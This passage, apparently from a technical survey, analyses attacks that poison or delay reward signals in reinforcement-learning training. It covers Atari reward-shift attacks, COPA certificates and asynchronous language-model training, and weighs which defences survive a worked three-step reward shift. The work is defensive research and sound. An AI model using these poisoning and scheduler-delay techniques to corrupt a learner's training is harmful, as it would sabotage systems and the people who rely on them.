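| Breakout, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | Not applicable | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the new method certified robustness to far more changes in the training data than COPA did, for a similar loss of performance. Its advantage was much smaller in Breakout. At a noise level of 1.5, it scored 320.8 and tolerated 7.6 changed trajectories, both close to COPA's results.

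In Half Cheetah, where the agent controls the joints of a simulated running robot, the average reward fell from 96.47 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels of 1, 2 and 3, a drop of at most about 14%. The drop was much larger in Breakout with C51, another learning algorithm, where the highest noise level reduced the score from 389.3 to 102.7.

Liu and colleagues also report that an attacker could poison 7.17% of the Freeway trajectories and the reward would fall by less than half, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The COPA figure is hard to interpret because 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. It may refer to a different data set or contain an error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

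As with COPA, the attacker may know the method, but it must not be able to predict the random noise. The certificates hold with a stated probability, which is 99.9% in these experiments. An action certificate guarantees only that the agent will do what it would have done with clean data, even if that is a bad choice. The reward certificate gives a minimum, and the real reward under attack may be much higher.

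The transition-level certificates hold only when a tiny share of the data is changed. The Freeway data set contains two million transitions, so the 160 changed transitions that its certificate allows are 0.008% of the total. An attacker who falsified 1% of all rewards, as in many of Maity and Mitra's examples, would change 20,000 transitions.

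## Experiments with training methods that account for delay

Most experiments on delay come from robotics and control, where researchers expect slow networks or sensors, rather than attackers, to cause delays. Some of the methods tested work well, but few of them deal with late rewards. None of the experiments in this section included an adversary who chose the delays.

### Late observations, actions, rewards and data

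Four different problems go by the name of delay:

- **Observation delay:** the agent sees the state as it was several steps ago.
- **Action delay:** the agent's command takes effect several steps after the agent chose it.
- **Reward delay:** the reward reaches the learner after its step.
- **Data age:** every record is correct and complete, but an older version of the policy produced it.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state a theorem that goes back to work from 2003. Observation delay, action delay and the time the agent takes to choose an action all affect its decisions in the same way, so only their sum matters. If observations arrive three steps late and actions take effect two steps late, the agent faces the same problem as if observations alone were five steps late.

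The theorem does not extend to late rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys methods for delays in observations, actions and messages between agents, but does not list reward delay as a type. A method described as delay-aware may therefore not help an agent whose rewards are late.

When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested each kind of delay separately, both of their algorithms performed better with late rewards than with late observations or actions. They suggest that an algorithm can eventually credit even a very late reward to the action that earned it. Late observations cause a more immediate problem because the agent has to act without knowing its current state.

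### Adding pending actions to the state

Suppose a robot sees a wall one metre ahead, but the image is three steps old. If it has since ordered three moves of 20 centimetres, the wall is now only 40 centimetres away. The image alone does not reveal this, but the image and the three orders together do. State augmentation gives the agent both:

1. The agent keeps a list of its last d actions, where d is the total delay.
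2. It joins this list to the latest observation and treats the result as the state.
3. It learns values or a policy for these enlarged states with an ordinary algorithm.
4. After each step, it adds the newest action to the list and removes the oldest.

If the delay is constant, the enlarged states form an ordinary Markov decision process, so the usual theory applies again. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With six possible actions, each observed state has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible action histories for four pending steps and 6⁸ = 1,679,616 for eight, and a table needs separate entries for each history.

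A neural network does not need a table, and its input grows only in proportion to the delay, but the network still has to learn how each pending action will change the state. Some methods first compress the history with either a recurrent network, which carries a summary from step to step, or a separately trained encoder, as in *DEER* (2024).

Even a perfect memory can't fully make up for delay. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for correctly naming the face of a coin, which someone tosses again at every step. Without delay, the agent is always right. If its answer takes effect one step late, it has to predict the next toss and is right only half the time. The list of past actions doesn't help, because the next toss hasn't happened yet when the agent chooses.

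*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) tested augmentation on six Atari games with constant action delays of zero to five steps, or up to a third of a second. The agent received the full queue of pending actions, which in principle gave it all the information it needed, but scores still fell significantly as the delay increased in every game except Ms. Pacman, where the results were mixed. The paper compares the delayed agent with the same agent without delay and reports scores only as curves.

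Wikman and colleagues give exact scores for BPQL, a more recent method for constant delays. Its actor, the network that chooses actions, uses the enlarged state. Its critic, the network that estimates values during training, uses the true state without delay, which simplifies its task. The table shows BPQL's scores in Half Cheetah, the simulated running robot. Random noise disturbs each action before it takes effect.

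| Noise, as a share of the action range | 3 steps late | 6 steps late | 12 steps late | 24 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,159 | 6,027 | 5,962 | 3,903 |
| 5% | 7,121 | 5,400 | 5,202 | 4,517 |
| 20% | 4,929 | 3,192 | 1,881 | 1,301 |

Without noise, the simulation is fully predictable, and doubling the delay from six steps to twelve made almost no difference. With 20% noise, the same change lowered the score by about 40%. Experiments in predictable simulations can therefore make a method look more tolerant of delay than it would be in a real machine. Each figure is the best average score that the agent reached at any test during training, so small differences mean little.

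Wang and colleagues also train the critic on corrected records. They found that even a one-step delay substantially harmed standard algorithms in four simulated robot tasks, and that delays of more than four steps made them fail completely. The critic is used only during training, when the late signals have arrived, so the learner can first put each observation and reward back at its proper time. Their method's advantage over an ordinary critic grew with the delay.

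This repair would also work for late rewards if they carried labels the learner could trust.

### Correcting stored trajectories

Augmentation causes a problem for agents that learn from a replay buffer, because each stored state includes actions that an older policy chose. If the policy has since changed, those actions no longer match what the agent would do.

Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, found that delay itself offers a way out. An action that has not yet taken effect can't have influenced the observations and rewards that the learner has stored so far. The learner can therefore replace that action in the record without making anything else in it wrong. Their algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), does this as follows:

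1. It picks a stored state, which consists of an observation, the list of recent actions and the measured delays.
2. It finds how many of the following steps were too early for a new action to have affected them.
3. It asks the current policy what it would do in the stored state, and writes the answer into the next step's list in place of the old action. It repeats this for each of the steps it found.
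4. It adds up the discounted rewards over these steps and the estimated value of the last corrected state. The result is the training target for the state it started from.

In one of the paper's examples, an old policy always moved left, the current one always moves right, and the delay is at most three steps. The next two stored steps are early enough, so the learner changes their most recent "left" entries to "right". It leaves the recorded positions and rewards unchanged.

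DCAC uses more real rewards in each target. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary one-step target carries over 99% of the error in the old value estimate. If the total delay is always five steps, DCAC can use five real rewards and carries over about 95% of the error, so the error shrinks roughly five times as fast per update.

Ramstedt and colleagues compared DCAC with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control, and gave both the enlarged states. The tasks were to control simulated robots, with a total delay that was either random or constant at one, three or five steps. One set of random delays came from recorded WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot. DCAC had a clear advantage at five steps and under the WiFi delays, although every method failed on the four-legged Ant robot when delays were random. The results, from six runs each, again appear only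 as curves.

A later test by Wikman and colleagues was much less favourable to DCAC. It covered five robot tasks under three kinds of random delay, with 5% noise on the actions. DCAC scored lower than SAC with no delay correction in 10 of the 15 combinations. This suggests that DCAC's advantage depends heavily on the conditions. It does not show that the earlier results were wrong, because the delays and noise differed from those in the original experiments.

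DCAC also relies on time stamps to measure each delay. The learner discards observations that arrive after newer ones, and Ramstedt and colleagues shortened the longest recorded delays in their calculations because newer messages almost always overtook messages delayed that long. This is reasonable for a WiFi connection, but an attacker who held up every message would make such long delays normal.

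In the paper, the robot calculates its own reward and sends the running total with each observation. The learner subtracts the last total it received to get the reward earned since then. With the rewards 1, 0, 4, 0 and −2, the totals are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 3. If the third and fourth messages are missing, the learner records 1, 0 and then 3 − 1 = 2. That 2 includes the rewards from all of the last three steps, but the learner can't determine how much each step earned.

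DCAC corrects the actions but not the rewards. If the record gives a step the reward from another step, DCAC still uses that reward to compute its target.

### Sending a plan for every possible delay

Methods for constant delay can handle random delays if the system makes every action wait for the longest possible delay. This is wasteful when most messages arrive quickly. Wikman and colleagues avoid the wait with an algorithm called ACDA:

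1. The machine sends an observation with its step number.
2. The agent replies with several plans: one in case the reply arrives after one step, another in case it arrives after two, and so on.
3. When the reply arrives, the machine knows how long it took. It follows the matching plan until a newer reply arrives.
4. Later observations tell the agent which delay occurred.

To write the plans, the agent has to predict what the machine will do until the reply arrives. It assumes that its earlier replies will take just as long as the new one. This assumption works well if delays change slowly, as they often did in Wikman and colleagues' recordings of WiFi traffic.

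The table gives the scores under delays recorded in a university library. SAC without augmentation trained directly on the delayed observations, while BPQL and augmented SAC always waited for the longest delay.

| | Half Cheetah | Walker (two legs) | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without augmentation | 3,325 | 514 | 955 |
| SAC with augmentation | 232 | 482 | 595 |
| BPQL | 3,209 | 995 | 939 |
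| DCAC | 1,040 | 232 | 266 |
| ACDA | 8,369 | 4,425 | 5,606 |

ACDA achieved the best score in 14 of the 15 combinations in the main comparison, partly because the constant-delay methods had to wait for the worst-case delay. When Wikman and colleagues also tried shorter assumed delays and added two kinds of random delay, ACDA was best in 15 of 25 combinations. That is still a good result, but a designer who knows the typical delay may do as well with a simpler method.

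These experiments assume that delays do not depend on what the agent's messages contain. An attacker could hold up only the messages that matter most, or alternate short and long delays so that the agent's guess about its earlier replies would often be wrong. Wikman and colleagues tested delays that varied independently from one message to the next and considered ACDA's performance acceptable, but random delays are a milder test than delays chosen to mislead the agent.

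### Redistributing a late reward

A reward may come long after the actions that earned it, even when every signal arrives on time. Ordinary Q-learning passes the reward back only one step at a time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates Q-learning needs to correct its estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that earned it:

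1. The learner collects complete episodes and the total reward of each.
2. It trains a recurrent network to predict the final total at every step, using only what has happened so far.
3. It gives each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. It adds any remaining difference between the predicted and the true total at the end of the episode.
5. It trains the agent on the new rewards.

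Suppose the five actions in the running example contributed 1, 0, 4, 0 and −2, but the environment gives only their sum, 3, as a reward at the end. After training on many similar episodes, the network might make the predictions in the second row.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | |
| Predicted total | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.8 | |
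| New reward | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.2 |

The new rewards also add up to 3. Since every episode keeps its total reward, the best policy stays the same even if the network's predictions are poor. This argument requires an undiscounted sum, because with discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step would change its weight.

If the final screen shows the score, the network could predict the total from that screen alone, and the early actions would get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore give the network the differences between consecutive states and, in Atari games, the current frame as well.

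RUDDER's developers first tested the method on small artificial tasks. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. The correct pair brings an immediate penalty of 50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other pair brings an immediate reward of 50. The agent must learn to accept a loss for a reward that comes 18 moves later. RUDDER learned this significantly faster than all the methods it was compared with. In another task, the agent had to defuse a bomb at varying distances, and RUDDER's advantage grew with the delay.

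The evidence from 52 Atari games is weaker. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone over three runs per game. RUDDER had the higher average score at the end of training in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. If each game were a coin toss between the two methods, RUDDER would win at least 29 about a quarter of the time. RUDDER learned faster in 32 games, which is slightly stronger evidence. The paper reports considerable improvements in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which the researchers selected because high scores in these games depend on delayed rewards.

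The method also has drawbacks, because the recurrent network takes time to train, has difficulty with very long episodes and may assign rewards to irrelevant steps. Later methods are meant to be simpler. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the total reward evenly over all steps, which would give each step in the example 0.6. Another method learns the new rewards from random parts of each episode.

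In all of RUDDER's tests, the task determined the delay. The learner wasn't told which action had earned the reward, but the total reward it received was genuine. The network's predictions depend on that total, so an attacker who falsified it would also falsify the rewards that the network learns to assign.

### Training across randomly drawn delays

A designer who can't predict the delay may train the agent on many different ones. Alves Neto describes this as an extension of domain randomisation, a method that roboticists use to prepare agents trained in simulation for the real world:

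1. The designer chooses a range of delays and the probability of each. The range may also include lost messages.
2. The simulator draws a delay from this range during training.
3. The agent acts and learns under that delay with an ordinary algorithm.
4. Over many draws, training favours the policy with the highest average reward.

The method is easy to add to existing software and doesn't require the agent to measure the delay, but it needs more training data, and how well it works depends on whether the range matches the real delays. Alves Neto recommends it for unpredictable delays, together with a policy that has some memory, but reports no experiment that isolates its effect.

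The unaugmented SAC agent in the experiments by Wikman and colleagues comes close to such a test, because it trained under random delays without any other adjustment. In Half Cheetah, it scored 2,064 against ACDA's 5,984 under a simulated network that switched between good and bad periods, 21 against 5,898 under simulated queueing delays, and 3,325 against 8,369 under the library recordings. Exposure to random delays was therefore not enough in these tasks. The agents were tested under the same kind of delay they trained on, so the results do not show how well randomisation prepares an agent for unfamiliar delays.

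Randomised training maximises average reward, which is the wrong measure when an attacker controls the delay. Suppose nine out of ten delays in training are short, and one policy earns 100 under short delays and 0 under long ones, for an average of 90. Another policy earns 80 under both. Randomised training favours the first policy, but an attacker who always causes the long delay reduces its reward to 0.

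Training for the worst case would favour the second policy. Alves Neto discusses methods that train agents against an opponent who disturbs the environment, but most of these methods were not designed for communication delays. Applying them to delay would require limiting what the opponent can do, just as the regret bounds need a delay limit or a total delay.

The table compares the conditions in the main experiments.

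| | What was late | How the delay arose | What the learner knew about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firoiu and colleagues | Actions | Constant | All pending actions |
| Wang and colleagues | Observations | Constant or varying | Correct times, once the signals had arrived |
| Ramstedt and colleagues | Observations and actions | Constant, random or recorded | Measured delays from time stamps |
| Wikman and colleagues | Observations and actions | Random or recorded | The delay of each reply, afterwards |
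| Arjona-Medina and colleagues | Rewards | Set by the task | Only the rewards themselves |

The learners in the first four rows could rely on correct information about the order or timing of events. Sarkar and colleagues' Atari attack removed this information from the rewards, so success in these experiments is weak evidence that the same methods would work against that attack.

### Old answers in the training of language models

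In reinforcement learning for language models, delay also arises because a model may need seconds to write one answer and many minutes to write another. In synchronous training, the system waits for every answer in a batch before it updates the model, so much of the hardware sits idle until the longest answer is finished.

In asynchronous training, some machines continuously generate answers with the latest copy of the model they have received, while others score the finished answers and update the model. If an answer takes five minutes to generate and the system makes one update per minute, the model will have been updated five times by the time the answer is ready.

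Neither idea is new. A3C, which Rajan and colleagues tested, already trained on experience from several agents working in parallel. *Stochastic Approximation with Delayed Updates* (2024) credits this arrangement with making training more stable. It also analyses how quickly learning converges when updates rely on old parameters. The convergence rates depend on the average or longest delay and on how quickly the influence of the environment's earlier states fades. The analysis covers a general class of update rules, not language models in particular.

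The reward for an old answer is still correct, but the current model might no longer write that answer, or might write it much more or less often. There are two common remedies.

One method limits how old an answer can be, measured in model versions. If the limit is four versions, the system either discards an answer that is five versions old or pauses new answers until the updates catch up with the writing. Discarding would make the model learn mainly from short answers, because long ones take the most time to write and are therefore the most likely to exceed the limit.

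The other remedy is to weight each token by the current model's probability of choosing it, divided by the old model's probability, which the system stores. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.4, the token gets a weight of 0.8. The learners for late bandit feedback correct their losses on the same principle.

For long answers, these weights can become extreme. If the current model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the weight of the whole answer is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. Many systems therefore weight tokens separately and limit the influence of ratios outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This keeps training stable but makes the correction approximate.

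The delays in such a system normally come from computing time, and the learner can measure them if each answer is labelled with the version number of the model that generated it. An attacker who controls the scheduler could still exploit an age limit by delaying selected answers until they are too old, which would remove them from training without changing any reward.

Weighting would not help if the attacker instead attached a reward to the wrong answer. The weight depends only on the two models' probabilities for the text, so the learner would give an answer the same weight whether or not its reward was correct.

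## Which defences cover rewards credited to the wrong action

The proofs about delayed feedback seem to contradict the Atari experiments. According to the proofs, an eight-round delay worsens a bandit learner's performance only slightly, but in the experiments, delays of at most eight steps prevented deep Q-networks from learning Pong and Breakout.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of papers study different problems. The proofs concern late rewards that the learner can match to their steps, whereas the attack by Sarkar and colleagues credits rewards to the wrong steps. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that late rewards can involve a credit assignment problem, in which the learner has to work out which action earned a reward. A trustworthy label showing each reward's step solves that problem, but the Atari learners had no such labels.

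This explanation is an inference from the papers' definitions. None of the papers states it, and nobody appears to have run the same attack with and without labels.

In the learner's records, a reward credited to the wrong action looks the same as one whose value has been changed. A delay attack can therefore be measured as falsification to work out which defences would withstand it.

### A shift of three steps

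Suppose an agent walks round a loop of 50 states. In state 1, it can press a button, which earns 1, or pass, which earns 0. In every other state, it can only walk on, which also earns 0. For 10,000 steps, the agent presses the button on every lap. An attacker delays every reward by three steps. The rewards have no labels showing which step earned them, so the learner stores each one with the step at which it arrives.

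| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | States 5 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two records per lap are wrong, or 4% of the total, but the wrong records include all 200 of pressing the button. The learner credits the reward to walking on from state 4, which the agent does whether or not it has pressed the button. Pressing and passing both have a recorded reward of 0 and lead to the same next state, so Q-learning learns the same value for both.

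Each wrong record is off by 1, so the falsification over 10,000 steps totals 400. For a shift of d steps, the general formula is

C = Σ |r_t − r_(t−d)|,

where r_t is the true reward at step t. This total depends on how much the rewards vary. A shift of one step would also give 400, and so would a shift of 30. A shift of 50 steps would do almost no harm, because each reward would land on the next press. If rewards never changed by more than 0.001 from one step to the next, a three-step shift would add up to at most 30. This fits the earlier explanation of why simulated walking robots often tolerate longer delays than the agents in Pong did.

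The total delay Λ, by contrast, ignores the values of the rewards and grows with the length of the delay. Here it is 3 × 10,000 = 30,000. If the labels survived, the cost would be of order √(T + Λ) = √40,000 = 200, before constants. But the agent can't lose more than 200 rewards in 200 laps, so neither 200 nor 400 is an informative limit for such a short run. The difference appears as training continues:

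| Steps | Largest possible loss | Late rewards: √(T + Λ) | Misassigned rewards: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 4,000,000 |

The square root comes from the bandit proofs. Tasks with changing states add further factors, but these do not grow with T.

### Defences against false rewards

Robust estimates such as the trimmed mean do not help in the loop, where all 200 records of pressing are false and the trimmed mean is 0 however long training lasts. Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.04, only about eight of the 200 records would be false, and the trimmed mean would stay close to 1. Clipping rewards to their known range would not help in the loop either, since 0 and 1 are both valid rewards.

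Maity and Mitra's model would allow the attacker to report the reward from three steps earlier, but not to choose when to do so. If the attacker shifted only a random 2% of the rewards, about four records of pressing would be false, and the trimmed mean would work again.

**Corruption budgets.** In the loop, C grows by 1 every 25 steps, so a regret bound of order √T + C grows in proportion to the length of training. If each lap is an episode, the attacker falsifies every episode. A budget bound would be useful against a short attack. If the shift lasted only 1,000 of a million steps, C would be about 40, while √T would be 1,000.

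The minimal-change defence assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change that favours a target policy. The three-step shift has no target policy and leaves pressing and passing tied, so neither action has a lead from which the agent could infer the true rewards. A scheduler attack with a target would rarely fit the assumption either, because the attacker can release only rewards that the task has already produced. In the loop, those rewards are all zeros and ones, while the smallest change usually requires values in between.

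**Error tables.** In the loop, every true 1 becomes a 0, and one in 49 true zeros becomes a 1. At these rates, the substitute-reward formula turns an observed 0 into 1 and an observed 1 into −48. The substitutes then have the correct average for each true reward level and add up to 1 in each lap, as the true rewards do. But the learner records 1 for both pressing and passing, and −48 for walking on from state 4. The correction therefore leaves pressing and passing tied and makes the error in state 4 about 48 times as large.

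Estimating the table from the most common observed rewards would not reveal the attack. The learner always observes 0 for pressing and 1 for walking on from state 4, so it would conclude that there were no errors.

### Certificates for recorded data

The trajectory certificates of Liu and colleagues count changed trajectories, however many steps the attacker alters in each. If the learner trains offline on a data set that stores each lap as a separate trajectory, a lap with one moved reward and a lap with 50 shuffled rewards each count as one change.

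Trajectory certificates therefore cover reordering if the attacker reaches only a few trajectories. In the earlier COPA example, the certificate covers four replaced trajectories, so it would hold if the attacker shifted the rewards in any four of the 200 laps. It gives no guarantee if the attacker shifts them in all 200.

A late reward can also arrive in the next trajectory. If the button were in state 49, its reward would arrive in state 2 of the following lap, so a single late reward would change two trajectories.

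Certificates that count individual transitions give less protection against this attack. The attack changes 400 of 10,000 transitions, or 4%, while the strongest action certificate for Freeway covered 0.008% on average.

### Defences built for delay

These proofs cover the loop only if each reward is still labelled with its step number, because without the labels the learner cannot carry out the update that the proofs analyse. In the episodic model of Kulkarni and colleagues, a labelled reward that arrived three steps late would not even add to Λ.

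**Anonymous delay in bandits.** When delayed rewards arrive without labels for the actions that earned them, a bandit learner can repeat the same action instead. With δ = 3, it would press for seven rounds in a row and ignore the early results. The agent can't do this in the loop, because it leaves state 1 after one press and can't press again until the next lap.

It could instead press on every lap for a long period, then pass on every lap for another, and compare the total rewards. This works here because there are only two policies to compare. With two actions in each of the 50 states, there would be about 10^15 policies.

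The Atari attacker also reacts to the learner. According to *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023), the adaptive method of Wang, Wang and Huang allows for delays that react to the learner, with regret of order √(δ + A ln A) × T^(2/3) for A arms and T rounds. With two arms, δ = 3 and 10,000 rounds, this expression is about 970.

An adversary that also sets the true losses in reaction to the learner is much harder to resist. *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) notes that policy regret then grows in proportion to T even without delay. Policy regret compares the learner with a fixed strategy, given how the adversary would have reacted to that strategy. The result for adaptive delays applies to an attacker who controls only the scheduler, because that attacker can't change the true losses.

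**Totals for each state.** Mondal and Aggarwal's algorithm requires the state in which a reward was earned, but not the step. If the late reward of 1 arrived labelled "state 1", the learner would credit it to the action it was using in that state. With 200 visits over ten periods and δ = 3, the algorithm would widen its confidence interval by 0.15, which is small compared with the true difference of 1 between pressing and passing.

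If the state label is missing too, the total for a period mixes rewards from all 50 states. Mondal and Aggarwal explain that their method then fails because the total no longer comes mainly from one action. The learner also has to set a delay limit in advance. If the limit is too high, only the regret bound increases, but if it is too low, their analysis no longer shows that regret grows more slowly than T.

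**Adding history to the state** does cover the three-step shift. If the state includes the agent's last three actions, state 4 after a press differs from state 4 after a pass. The learner finds that the reward arrives only after a press and carries its value back to that action. With γ = 0.9, pressing is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, more than passing in each lap.

In the model in *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback*, only a limited number of recent actions can affect the reward that arrives now, so an agent can include those actions in its state. If an attacker varied the delay between zero and three steps, the reward would still arrive while the agent remembered the action that earned it. However, the usual theory requires the reward to follow a fixed rule given this enlarged state, and an attacker who reacts to the learner can break that rule. The method also fails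 if the attacker discards the reward or holds it longer than the memory lasts.

**Training across random delays.** Suppose that during training the shift were equally likely to be any whole number of steps from zero to six. About one press in seven would keep its reward, so pressing would have an average recorded reward of about 0.14, compared with 0 for passing. Ordinary Q-learning could then learn to press, but a learner using a trimmed mean could not, because it would treat the correctly credited rewards as outliers. An attacker who always chose a three-step shift would remove pressing's advantage.

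Random delays in a simulator prepare a policy for late observations and actions, but the simulator can still supply every reward on time. Changes to rewards after deployment can harm the agent only if it is still learning.

**Episode totals.** The shift leaves the total reward of each lap unchanged. RUDDER learns from these totals and redistributes them over the steps. It could therefore still link pressing to the reward if it used only the totals and ignored the misassigned rewards. It would lose this protection if the attacker dropped rewards or moved them into another episode.

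A learner could also consider every possible pairing of rewards and steps. Vashagh describes such a defence for language-model agents. The agent makes a separate decision for each of the six possible orders of three tool responses, and abstains if no option gets enough votes. The defence concerns single decisions and would be hard to apply to training, since even eight rewards have 40,320 possible orders.

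The table shows whether each defence's main assumption holds in the loop when the attacker shifts every reward by three steps and the learner has no labels.

| Defence | Main assumption | Does it hold in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust estimates | Only a small share of each pair's records is false | No, all records of pressing are false |
| Corruption budget | Total falsification grows more slowly than training | No, it grows by 1 every 25 steps |
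| Minimal-change defence | The attacker makes the smallest change that favours its target policy | No, the shift has no target |
| Error table | Errors depend only on the true reward | No, they depend on the step |
| Trajectory certificate | The attacker changes only a few trajectories | No, but it would for an attack on a few laps |
| Labelled delay | The learner knows each reward's step | No |
| Anonymous delay | The learner can repeat one action | No, but it could repeat a whole policy |
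| Totals for each state | The learner knows each reward's state | No, unless the state label survives |
| History in the state | The delay follows a fixed rule and fits in the agent's memory | Yes |
| Random delays in training | The attacker's delays resemble those in training | No, the attacker can always choose the most harmful one |
| Episode totals | Every reward arrives within its own episode | Yes |

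The two methods that cover the shift come from research on delays not caused by an attacker. They work because the attacker in this example is predictable and, unlike Sarkar and colleagues' attacker, discards no rewards.

### Returning rewards to their own steps

Sarkar and colleagues raise the question of whether learning methods could depend less on the exact timing of signals. One candidate is to use a trusted label to put each reward back in its own transition:

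1. The learner stores the state, action and next state under the number of the step, and leaves the reward blank.
2. When a reward arrives, the learner verifies its label and finds the matching record.
3. It fills in the reward, and only then uses the record for training.

In the loop, this would correct all 400 false records and reduce C to 0. The trimmed mean for pressing would return to 1. The learner would need to keep only about three incomplete records at a time, and the remaining harm would come from ordinary late feedback. If the attacker also changed the values of a few rewards, the defences against false rewards could handle those.

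The closest published experiment comes from Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their theory concerns late observations and actions, but they also tested late rewards. Two agents had to pass through a gap in a wall and reach their targets on a grid. Each step cost 1, and the agents earned 10 when both had arrived. The rewards arrived a fixed number of steps late, and Q-learning handled them in three ways:

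- **No repair:** the learner stored each reward with the observation and action current at its arrival. It never received the last few rewards of an episode, including the 10 for success. Learning suffered severely.
- **No loss, but wrong pairing:** the learner collected the remaining rewards at the end of the episode but still credited them to the wrong actions. It behaved like an agent whose actions take effect late and whose learning algorithm ignores this, which is a harder learning problem.
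- **Correct pairing:** the learner held each transition until its own reward arrived and collected the remaining rewards at the end. Its performance matched that of a learner without reward delay.

This supports the idea that correct pairing removes most of the harm. But the delay was constant and not set by an adversary, so the learner could find the right transition by counting steps. Pairing a reward with the wrong action also usually made no difference to its value, because every reward except the last was −1. The agents' states included their recent actions too, which helps even without correct pairing. Nobody appears to have published a test of this repair against an adversary who chooses the delays.

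Other methods depend on a fixed delay in the same way. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) uses late observations to repair records after an episode ends. If observations arrive τ steps late, the observation received at step t + τ shows the state at step t, so the learner can add it to the record for step t. An attacker who varied the delay would make this method insert the wrong state, unless the observations had trustworthy time-step labels.

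Correct pairing also suits some algorithms better than others. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, updates each estimate using the value of the agent's actual next action. Sintes and colleagues point out that when the learner holds a transition back, an older policy may have chosen that action. They expect the resulting bias to grow with the delay. The bias is negligible for tables with infrequent updates but could be a serious problem for neural networks.

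### Dropped and permanently withheld rewards

A label can show which reward is missing, though it can't restore it. Suppose the button gives a reward of 1 on a random half of the 200 presses and 0 on the rest, and the attacker discards all 100 of the 1s. The remaining records are all 0, so a learner that ignored the gaps would conclude that pressing never produces a reward. A learner that counts the gaps, and knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, can work out that the true average is between 0 and 0.5. If the attacker discarded only four of the 1s, the range would be 0.48 to 0.50. The label therefore limits how far a few dropped rewards can mislead the learner, but an attacker who discards many of them can still hide which action is better.

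Withholding a reward indefinitely has the same effect, except that the learner doesn't know whether it will still arrive. If the attacker in the original loop withheld all 200 rewards for pressing until the end of training, Λ would be about a million and √(T + Λ) about 1,000. In general, Λ would be about T²/100 and its square root about T/10, so regret would again grow in proportion to the length of training, even though every reward was genuine and correctly labelled.

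Mondal and Aggarwal's method has a similar limit. It can't handle whole rewards whose delays have no upper limit, even if long delays are rare. It can handle a reward that keeps arriving in ever smaller parts, such as a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, because the total outstanding at any time stays small. A learner with trusted labels can set a deadline and count any reward that misses it as dropped. This limits how long records stay incomplete, but it lets an attacker who can hold rewards past the deadline remove any reward it chooses.

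## Protecting the timing of rewards in working systems

Returning each reward to its own transition works only if the label that links them is reliable. In a working robot, several programs handle a reward before it reaches the training record, and an attacker who controls one of them may be able to record a genuine reward under the wrong step. Designers therefore have to choose where to attach the label and how to protect it.

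### From sensor reading to training record

Take a car that is learning to keep its lane and chooses a steering action every 50 milliseconds. Step 120 lasts from 6.00 to 6.05 seconds after the start. Its reward goes through five stages:

1. At 6.05 seconds, the camera takes a picture that shows where the steering has taken the car.
2. The scheduler decides when the reward program may run.
3. The reward program finds the lane markings in the picture and converts the car's distance from the centre of the lane into a number.
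4. The robot's software sends this number to the learner in a message.
5. The learner stores the number with a state, an action and a next state.

Suppose an attacker who controls the scheduler delays the reward calculation by eight steps, or 400 milliseconds. If the reward program stamps its result with the current time, the timestamp is 6.45 seconds, the end of step 128. The learner then credits the reward to the wrong action, even though the clock is correct and nobody has forged anything. Stamping the message when it is sent or received has the same problem, because both happen after the delay.

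The sensor therefore has to attach the timestamp when it takes the picture, and the reward program has to copy that timestamp onto its result. A reward calculated at 6.45 seconds then still carries the time 6.05, so the learner can assign it to step 120 instead of only checking the order in which rewards arrive.

A step identifier, such as "episode 7, step 120", is safer than a time stamp alone, because sensors and controllers often run at different rates. The controller can issue the identifier with each action, and the sensor software can attach it to the reading that shows the result. The time stamp is still useful for measuring how late a reward is and matching readings from several sensors.

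A reward program that runs late and fetches the latest picture may put a correct identifier on the wrong reward. For example, it could calculate the reward for step 128 and label it 120. To reward step 120, it has to fetch the picture that carries that step's identifier. Any digital signature must cover the picture and its identifier together, or an attacker who can alter messages could combine a genuine picture with another step's identifier.

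### Message security in ROS 2

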